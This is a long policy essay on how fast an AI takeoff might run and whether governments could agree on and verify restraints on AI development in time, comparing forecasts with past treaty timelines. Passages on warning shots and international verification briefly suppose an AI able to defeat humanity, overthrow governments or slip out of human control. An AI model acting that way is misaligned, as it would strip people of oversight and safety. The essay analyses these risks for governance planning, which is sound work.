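AI companies improve their models by buying more chips and by improving the software, which includes training methods as well as code. To improve the software, researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. If the idea works, they use it in the next large training run. If an AI system can do this work, a company can add to its research staff by running many copies of the system at once. If the larger staff then builds a better system, the company can run copies of that one instead, and repeating this loop is what would drive a software intelligence explosion.

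Some of these jobs matter more to the loop than others. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo leads, separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding lets a company start experiments sooner, but it helps little once every chip is busy. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it still helps when the number of chips is fixed. The forecasters therefore expect taste to drive most of any software intelligence explosion.

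Several things could slow the loop in which AI systems improve AI. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Experiments also need chips, and a million AI systems doing research on the chips that a thousand people used before would spend most of their time waiting. A better algorithm doesn't improve those systems until the company has trained a new model with it, which can take months for the largest models. If software gains run out, further progress needs more chips, and therefore more factories and power plants.

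### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips could do with it. Suppose that A grows as all the research effort so far, raised to a power r, and that AI systems do all the new research:

> A ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r
>
> new research effort per month ∝ A
>
> each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before

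The last line follows from the other two. Doubling A requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the amount of research done per month, so the next one takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, done at twice the rate, so it takes 0.89 times as long.

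The number r therefore measures how fast returns diminish, much like Bostrom's recalcitrance. Doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Second doubling (months) | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 74 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 10 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the same r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the Oxford research group Forethought. They define it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is the exponent in the formula. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, also uses an r with a threshold at 1, but applies it to doublings in how much AI speeds up research. The two sets of figures are therefore only roughly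 comparable.

The model is too simple to give the date or length of a takeoff by itself. If r stays above 1, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 27 months when r is 1.2. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall or some other limit must slow growth. The three-month first doubling is also an assumption. If it took six months, every figure in the table would double.

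The model's most important omission is probably the chips needed for experiments. Suppose that doubling the AI staff raises useful research by only 41 per cent, because the staff share the same chips. With an r of 1.2, each doubling would then take 26 per cent more time than the last, instead of 11 per cent less. Progress would speed up only if r exceeded 2. So someone can accept the usual estimates of r and still doubt that there will be an explosion.

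There is little evidence on whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this using spending on staff and computing at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers substituted well for chips. But when they allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, researchers and chips were needed together. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle which version is right, and none of those companies had the kind of AI staff a takeoff would involve.

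### Early arguments about speed

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against a sudden jump. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it, which companies will already be using. He therefore expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although such growth would be unprecedented. Yudkowsky had argued for a much faster course, in which an AI improves itself and quickly surpasses everything around it.

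In 2023, Davidson built a model to estimate how long a takeoff would last. He divided AI research and other mental work into many tasks and estimated how much more computing power AI would need to go from doing 20 per cent of them to doing all of them. In the model, this gap closes faster as AI takes over more of the research. His median estimate for the time from 20 to 100 per cent was about three years. The model originally put human-level AI around 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

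### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson asked whether an explosion could happen without new chips. They gathered estimates of how much research it had taken to make various kinds of software more efficient, including image-recognition programs. Most of the resulting values of r were above 1, but some were below. They concluded that the feedback loop could well overcome diminishing returns.

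In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated its size. They started from the moment when AI can do all of AI research and varied three quantities:

- how much faster software improves at first, from about 2 to 32 times the recent pace
- the value of r, from about 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle
- how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, from about 6 to 16 factors of ten.

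They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in less than a year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would.

These figures don't directly give the length of a takeoff. Three years of recent progress is a great deal, but the estimate doesn't specify how much progress separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it, so three years' worth may not be enough. The figures also rest on efficiency trends from a period when companies were adding chips every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips.

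### AI 2027 and its revisions

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors. The forecasters set out a series of milestones, estimated how long people alone would need to get from each to the next, and divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if people would need ten years and AI made research twenty times as fast, the step would take six months. In their calculation, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

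The same group published a new model in December 2025. It begins with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The next milestone is an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. The model ends at superintelligence, defined as an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

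A fast takeoff is less likely in the new model. In its median case, if better research taste were the only thing speeding up research after full automation, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In the simple model's terms, this roughly means that r fell from about 2 to about 0.8. It fell mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which they now based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. The model also includes new chips and better coding, so progress could still speed up in the median case.

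The uncertainty is very wide. Doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent they did so at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* calculation. Some runs went from full automation of research to superintelligence within months. In others the explosion died out, and superintelligence was delayed until more chips were available.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then adjusted the results by judgement. The model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and Lifland raised this to 30. He raised the chance of it following within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. That means 17 points of the final three-year figure come from his judgement. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, because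 the intelligence explosion is so poorly understood.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, added the time needed to train a new AI model. The group's earlier forecasting model had assumed that new algorithms would improve the AI staff at once. Including training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from another research group suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed. This pointed to faster takeoffs, and he raised his estimates slightly.

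A third forecaster, whose estimates first appeared in the update, allowed for unknown delays by giving a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months. He also capped many of the longest simulations at two, five or ten years, because AI would probably speed up chip-making in that time. All the forecasts in the update assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a government or company that slowed it on purpose would make the takeoff longer.

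| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | From AI that can do 20 per cent of mental tasks to AI that can do all of them | Median of about 3 years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | From human level to superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Progress squeezed into less than a year after AI research is fully automated | More than 3 years' worth: 60 per cent; more than 10: 20 per cent |
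| Lifland, December 2025 | From an automated coder to superintelligence | Under 1 year: 30 per cent; under 3 years: 60 per cent |

Lifland measures takeoff from the point when AI can write all of a company's code but may still choose experiments badly. If takeoff starts only when AI roughly matches people at everything, his figures overstate its length. He gave a 40 per cent chance that takeoff, measured from his earlier starting point, would last longer than three years.

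### What AI companies' own figures show

The models need data on how much AI now speeds up AI research, and the companies hold most of it. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot reveal this effect. It began publishing its own figures on 17 September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development.

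IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and Slack messages for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude looked into how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. By this measure Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, up from below 1 per cent in February. By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of it with full autonomy.

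A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is fast, and it is direct evidence that AI is taking on more of the work that the feedback loop needs. But the underlying change may have been more gradual, because a task counts only once it passes a threshold, and many tasks that were just below it in the spring could have passed it at about the same time. Claude also graded the work of Claude models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

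The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster research is going. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a project that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If tasks that took up 26 per cent of researchers' time took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that people checking code had become Anthropic's bottleneck.

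Estimates of the actual speed-up differ widely. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 thought on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured a gain of only 4 to 20 per cent in a study of programmers. It thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Coding is also only part of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

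The volume of code AI writes is a poor guide to productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported an eightfold rise in code output but noted that the gain in productivity was unclear. AI can write long programs that add little, and somebody still has to decide what is worth building.

One of Anthropic's experiments bears more closely on research taste. Staff compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research programme, but the AI Futures Project's forecast depends most on this kind of judgement.

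METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. The trend doesn't show how much of this speedup comes from AI doing the research, since companies were also spending far more on computing and training.

METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete may stop working during a takeoff. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Longer tasks cost much more to build, and skilled people must complete each one for comparison. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up on the measure by 2027, leaving outsiders unable to tell steady growth from explosive growth. Governments would then find it harder to recognise a takeoff while it was happening.

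### How fast the chips arrive

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

New chips could contribute more to a long takeoff than to a short one. If AI research sped up a hundredfold within a year, chip sales growing 2.5-fold could add little to it, and companies would depend on getting more from the chips they already had. Over five years at the same pace, quarterly sales would grow about a hundredfold. Epoch AI's figure therefore makes a long takeoff with plenty of experiments look plausible, but it doesn't show whether software alone could produce a short one. It also covers chips sold to all buyers, and the number that a single company uses for research may grow faster or slower.

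In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops besides the one in software. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots also build the chips and factories. They expect these loops to start more gradually, because building things takes time, but to become very fast later. They also think a software explosion would concentrate power in one company or country, while an explosion that included factories would involve many countries and industries. This longer takeoff would be easier to see from outside, since so many new factories would be hard to hide.

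### The case for a longer course

The researcher Ege Erdil doubts that software can improve very far without more chips. In an April 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argued that better algorithms have historically come alongside more computing power, because researchers need that power to discover and test them. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips might gain little from a huge AI staff. Erdil also thought AI still lacked abilities needed for full automation, and that developing them would take far more computing power.

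In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which will be slow. A hospital that gets an excellent diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

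The argument that organisations change slowly is stronger for the wider economy than for an AI company. A company that builds AI has strong reasons to reorganise around it, and can do so without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change. Capabilities could therefore advance quickly inside a few companies while daily life changed slowly. But AI companies have organisational delays too, such as the queue for human code review at Anthropic. A company can shorten that queue by checking code less carefully, which would make research faster but more dangerous.

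The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks matters more for the length of a takeoff. Much of AI research is checkable, because an experiment either improves a test score or doesn't. But somebody has to choose which experiments are worth the computing time, and a poor choice may not become apparent for months. If AI is much worse at making these choices than at coding, it could automate most of the work and progress would still be limited by how fast people can choose. Anthropic's figures on how well AI chooses next steps are evidence against a large gap, but they cover only choices made within a single session.

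Ordinary users also report less change than forecasters expect. One reader told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models are less useful because they are weak at learning on the job. He still expects superintelligence by 2030. Office experience is weak evidence about AI research, where companies have the best models and build their tools around them.

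### When a takeoff starts and how long it lasts

Much of the public argument about AI is over when human-level AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how long the takeoff will last after that. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 may think the takeoff will last six months, while someone who expects it next year may think the takeoff will last a decade.

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates for takeoff much more often than its estimate of how long takeoff would last. Its December 2025 model put the arrival of a superhuman coder up to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By mid-2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. This supports the scenario's account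 of the years before takeoff but doesn't test its account of takeoff, which had not yet begun in the scenario either.

In one of the group's newer methods for estimating such dates, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made coding twice as fast in mid-2026, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding twenty times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder's arrival in the spring of 2028, but the method does not estimate what happens afterwards.

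Even the predicted dates depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one uncertain setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling of task length gets easier. METR's alternative model uses 8 settings instead of 33 and predicts the automation of nearly all AI research around 2032.

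The best-known forecasts usually combine when a takeoff will start with how long it will last. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil about 20 per cent. This would require the explosion to start soon and move quickly, and Erdil's lower figure could reflect doubts about either. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that doesn't mean he expects a takeoff to last fourteen years.

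In his latest forecast, from November 2026, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In that case, the rest of the takeoff would have to fit into twelve months. Christiano is known for expecting a gradual takeoff, and this forecast is consistent with his earlier argument. Weaker systems did come first and companies did use them, as he had expected, but the last stretch could still be short.

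It is also unclear whether an early start makes a fast takeoff more likely. In the AI Futures Project's model, early takeoffs tend to be fast, because both are more likely when research is easy to automate. Kokotajlo suspects that later takeoffs may be faster. If human-level AI arrives late, companies will already have enormous numbers of chips, and a new method that could use them well might improve very quickly. On his view, extra years before the takeoff would give governments more time to prepare but perhaps less time to react once it began.

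## Comparing the time states need with the time a takeoff leaves

Under the timing condition, states must recognize the shock, reach an agreement and implement it before the point of no return. Past crisis agreements took from 17 days to more than eight years, and forecasts of a takeoff's length range from a few months to many years, so states could have ample time or none, depending on which figures apply.

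The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume governments need one month to recognise the shock and three months to put rules into practice. The time to agree comes from three past cases, and the last three columns show what happens if the point of no return comes 3, 12 or 48 months after the shock.

| Pace of agreement | Total needed (months) | 3 months available | 12 months available | 48 months available |
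|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (17 days) | 4.6 | 1.6 too late | 7.4 to spare | 43.4 to spare |
| 1986 nuclear conventions (5 months) | 9 | 6 too late | 3 to spare | 39 to spare |
| Pandemic Agreement (64 months) | 68 | 65 too late | 56 too late | 20 too late |

If states have three months, even an instant agreement would come too late, because recognition and implementation alone take four months. If states agreed as quickly as the Security Council did on Resolution 1373, they would have to cut implementation to about six weeks to finish in time.

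Twelve months is enough if states agree as fast as they did in 1986 and implementation takes less than six months. If they agree as fast as they did on Resolution 1373, they have ten months for implementation. The Pandemic Agreement took 64 months to negotiate, and talks at that pace would miss even the 48-month deadline. To meet it, negotiators would have to finish in under 44 months.

These totals are rough, because the historical times already include some recognition lag and adding a month for it counts part of the lag twice. A larger error makes the totals too low. All three times end at adoption, but only Resolution 1373 made rules binding at that point. The Notification Convention did not bind the United States until 908 days after Chernobyl. Counting to that date raises the 1986 total from 9 months to about 34, far beyond a 12-month deadline. The agreements in the two fast cases also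 required little of the strongest states, so one that restrained American and Chinese developers would probably take longer than either.

### The same takeoff with an earlier or later shock

The date of the shock can matter as much as the length of the takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an 18-month takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up, so AI covers half the distance in the first 15 months and the other half in the last three. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

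The next table uses the share of progress from Gan's equations and puts the point of no return at the end of the takeoff, in month 18.

| When the shock comes | Progress by then | Months left | Pace of Resolution 1373 | Pace of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before the takeoff | None | 24 | 19.4 to spare | 15 to spare |
| Month 6 | 10 per cent | 12 | 7.4 to spare | 3 to spare |
| Month 12 | 29 per cent | 6 | 1.4 to spare | 3 too late |
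| Month 15 | About half | 3 | 1.6 too late | 6 too late |

If alarming events depend on what AI can do, most of them will come late in a takeoff of this shape. Ministers who first became alarmed when AI was halfway through its rise in capability would be more than a year into the takeoff, with three months left. A shock from a weaker system, before the takeoff began, would give them two years.

A pause has a similar problem. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a useful pause must begin before the risk passes an acceptable limit, last long enough for safety research to help, and end before the country that paused loses its lead. There may be few starting dates that satisfy all three.

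### When the point of no return comes early

Putting the point of no return at the end of the takeoff gives states a generous amount of time, because Kokotajlo argues that it could come years before any AI visibly held power. If it came in month 12 instead of month 18, every interval in the table would shrink by six months. A shock in month 6 would then leave six months, which is too short at the 1986 pace, and a shock in month 15 would come three months after the last chance to act.

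Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives physical reasons to expect an early point of no return. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that a developer has deleted them all. To contain a dangerous model, states would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. The point of no return might therefore come when a developer finishes training the model or a thief copies it, before it has harmed anyone.

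Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could greatly help to build a more harmful one. On that definition, the point of no return could come near the start of Gan's takeoff, in which case only a shock before the takeoff would help. But Barnett says only that containment after training is prohibitively difficult in some cases, not that no agreement could achieve it. Governments also have no clear signal that they are close to the point of no return, so Barnett advises them to act early.

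One reader objected that a point of no return depends on the means of intervening, and Kokotajlo agreed. For example, an agreement that only limits new training runs would stop being useful sooner than one that also lets inspectors switch off chips. A stronger agreement therefore gives states more time, but it would probably take longer to negotiate.

### Why implementation may take longest

In one evening, the Security Council can adopt a resolution that binds every state, but governments would still have to find the large computing sites, stop the forbidden work and check that it had not started again elsewhere.

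Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed timetable in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. They think states could locate the largest data centres in days or weeks, because they are huge and use a lot of power. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 advanced chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes inspections less effective.

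The draft gives each state 120 days after entry into force to move every cluster of more than 16 such chips into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters chose this deadline, and they accept that moving chips could take longer if states first had to build space for them. Governments also miss easier deadlines. Two months after the reports required by Resolution 1373 were due, 52 of 189 governments had still not submitted them.

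Stopping the work is the quickest step, since a company can halt a training run and a government can cut the power. Checking that the work has stopped takes longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors were allowed into the data centres. Inspectors can count chips on the first day, but finding out what the chips are computing is much harder.

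The equipment that would show this would take years to prepare, according to three estimates. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post about a proposal for joint American and Chinese monitoring, puts the time at one to two years. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and set up a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a hostile state, and think fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two years.

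| What implementation consists of | Time to implement | Total at the pace of Resolution 1373 (months) | Total at the 1986 pace (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first table's assumption | 3 months | 4.6 | 9 |
| Moving chips to declared sites | 120 days | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Monitoring equipment in data centres | 1 to 2 years | 13.6 to 25.6 | 18 to 30 |
| Secure controls fitted to existing chips | 3 to 7 years | 37.6 to 85.6 | 42 to 90 |

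In the last two rows, implementation takes longer than the negotiation, and both negotiating paces miss a 12-month deadline. Negotiating four and a half months faster makes little difference if engineers then need two years. The engineers could start before the diplomats finish, or before any shock, but few governments have paid for much of this work. In 2026 IFP, a Washington policy institute, was still recommending that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking compliance.

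AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states could start a slowdown without waiting for new technology. Each country would place human inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. The companies already keep most of these records, and the article argues that inspections could support a slowdown for years while engineers built a better system.

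This is a good argument that the technical work could be quick. Access is harder, because American and Chinese inspectors would see the most valuable secrets of each other's companies. AI Frontiers replies that both countries can steal most of these secrets anyway, but a government may still refuse to hand them to a rival. Human inspection would shorten implementation, but negotiators might need longer to agree on it.

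States would also have to recruit the inspectors. Inspectors reached Syria four days after the decision in 2013 because an organisation with trained staff already existed, and there is no such organisation for AI. Setting one up can be slow. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

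### A short halt and a lasting regime

States could implement a short halt much faster than a permanent set of rules. Two governments could sign a one-page agreement to stop all training runs above a certain size for 90 days and let inspectors visit a list of known sites. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, they could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let the other side confirm it. This would also stop people from using existing AI systems, so a long shutdown would be very expensive for both governments.

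Such a halt would take about two months if recognition took one month, negotiation 17 days and implementation two weeks. That would make it the only measure considered here that fits into a three-month interval.

But a halt weakens over time. Barnett argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would have to cover research as well, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could reliably find a site that small. Chips also accumulate during a halt. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind the halted leader would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but under six months two years into it.

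To keep restrictions in place for longer, governments would have to define forbidden research, pay for inspections, settle disputes and decide what happens when a country leaves. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles and still leaves several technical definitions to annexes. An unfinished annex can delay a treaty for a long time, as one has with the Pandemic Agreement.

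### What AI could speed up

AI could help diplomats draft and translate clauses, compare hundreds of proposed changes and look for compromises, but this would save only limited time. In 1986, the experts' negotiation took 25 of the 153 days between the Chernobyl accident and the adoption of the nuclear accident conventions. Even if AI had cut those 25 days to zero, states would still have needed more than four months. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement had plenty of possible wordings for technology transfer but disagreed about whether companies should have to share their know-how.

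AI also can't make a government want an agreement. The Center for American Progress reports that on 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause on AI "because the Chinese won't pause". A better-drafted agreement would not change his mind, but a convincing way to check that China was complying might.

Responsibility for AI is unclear in both the American and Chinese governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution clearly controls the evaluation of AI models. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI. Software can prepare a briefing for each of these offices in minutes, but their leaders still have to decide who speaks for the country. Parliaments would need time for hearings and votes, and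 workers would still have to move the chips.

AI may save more time in checking compliance. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use AI systems to search a company's records and flag suspicious activity for people to examine. But each government would have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the system. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the same monitoring proposal, expects AI to be weak at enforcing a deal when the deal has to start, and considerably better later. The AI systems most useful for enforcement might also speed up AI research, so by the time they could save governments several months, the takeoff might be much faster.

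### Whether a fast takeoff leaves any time

Some writers conclude that a fast takeoff would leave states too little time to act. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to stop it, so any disaster that served as a warning would have to come from a much weaker system. *Introducing Plan A* expects even a nimble and competent government to struggle if the world went from normal life to superintelligence within a year or two.

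The arithmetic supports the conclusion that states would have too little time if a takeoff lasted less than four months, with no earlier shock and no preparation. In a takeoff of one or two years, states working at the 1986 pace could finish within twelve months if the shock came at the start and implementation took three months. They would run out of time only if the shock came late, implementation was slow, the point of no return came early, or bargaining was harder than in 1986. All of these are plausible, and one could be enough.

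Others expect weaker systems to cause serious trouble before a takeoff begins, which would leave much more time. The break-ins that Anthropic began to disclose on 30 July 2026 may be an example. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the United States and China act. If the point of no return came at the start of that year, governments would have had about 41 months from the first disclosure. Five months of negotiation and two years of implementation would leave twelve months for recognition, until the end of July 2027. By the end of November 2026, four of those months had passed, and the American government still did not accept the incidents as a reason to restrain its developers.

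That margin is easily lost. If the point of no return came six months earlier, recognition would have to end by January 2027. If it stayed at the start of 2030 but negotiations took 35 months, the average for multilateral agreements, states would have only about two months for implementation, even if recognition had ended by the end of November 2026. Early shocks therefore leave enough time only if governments treat fairly mild incidents as a reason to begin negotiating.

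### Whether a slow takeoff is easier

A slower takeoff would give states longer to negotiate, but it might not make agreement easier, because gradual change may never produce an event alarming enough to make them start. Suppose a sharp shock came 12 months before the point of no return. If governments needed 9 months in all to recognise the problem, agree and implement the agreement, they would succeed. Now suppose they had 48 months but saw only a series of small incidents. If they took 12 months to recognise the problem, 35 to agree and 3 to implement the agreement, they would need 50 months and would fail.

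Delay can also make agreement harder. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, many limited AI systems drive a slow takeoff and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing it. Barnett expects businesses, armies and private users to come to depend on AI, which would make restraint look like a bigger sacrifice each year. Such resistance means states need longer to agree, but it doesn't bring the point of no return closer.

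Past cases support this only in part. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are the closest comparison, since the same Council imposed similar kinds of duties, first just after an attack and then without a new one. Resolution 1540 took about twelve times as long, but that was still only seven months. Adding a month for recognition and three for implementation gives 11 months, well within a slow takeoff. The talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on without a shock to speed them up, fit the pessimistic view better. Even a strong shock does not guarantee speed, as the Pandemic Agreement showed.

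A longer takeoff also leaves more time for a shock. Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff lasts one year and has a 20 per cent chance of producing an event that prompts governments to act. If a four-year takeoff had the same chance each year, the chance of at least one such event would be 59 per cent. The longer takeoff would be less likely to produce one only if the yearly chance fell below about 5.4 per cent. In either case, some of these events would come too late to help. Several smaller alarms might also add up, as they do in *Introducing Plan A*, where repeated scares like the one over Claude Mythos convince American leaders that they are losing control.

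A slow takeoff therefore probably still makes agreement easier, unless it delays governments by longer than the extra time it gives them. That could happen if AI became too profitable to restrain before anything frightened the governments that control it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by starting without waiting for a shock, as they did for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which took about two years. But that treaty did not require China and the United States to hold back their leading developers, and no past case shows how long they would take to agree to that.

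## Preparing agreements in advance and slowing development to gain time

Governments could do some of the work of a crisis agreement before the crisis by drafting text, agreeing on what would count as an emergency and training the people who would respond. Slowing AI development would give governments more time by delaying the point of no return. The two approaches depend on each other, because most proposed pauses are too short to negotiate anything from scratch.

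### Texts drafted before a crisis

Governments agree faster when a text is already prepared. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements, which governments would draft now and adopt when a crisis makes them politically possible. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants. An American-led draft was ready years before enough countries wanted it, so negotiators could finish quickly once enough did.

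Governments would settle an agreement's scope, main duties and technical language in advance. They would write it in modules, so that after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen they could adopt the rules on biology without waiting for those on finance or weapons. They could also agree on red lines, meaning AI risks they all consider unacceptable, and on a procedure to follow if each is crossed. For example, governments might have to share what they knew about a threat if evidence emerged that somebody was using AI to design a biological weapon. This would also shorten the recognition lag, because they would already have agreed on what such evidence meant.

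The main objection is that the drafters would put off the hardest questions. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text, and such disputes made past negotiations slow. Experts saved time in 1986 by starting from the IAEA's earlier guidelines, but prepared wording would not have settled the dispute after COVID-19 over who should supply vaccines. The Kigali negotiators also had an existing treaty to amend, the Montreal Protocol, whereas no AI treaty yet binds both China and the United States.

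An agreement drafted in advance may also not suit the crisis that occurs. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Leicht cites the European Union's AI Act as a warning. The act began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government reopened compromises their advisers had already reached, and the law almost failed. Talks that start with deepfakes and end with military advantage could be disrupted in the same way. Leicht still wants proposals "in the drawer", as long as they are narrow and leaders can adopt some parts without the rest. A clause on inspecting data centres, for example, would be useful after many kinds of crisis, including ones its drafters did not foresee.

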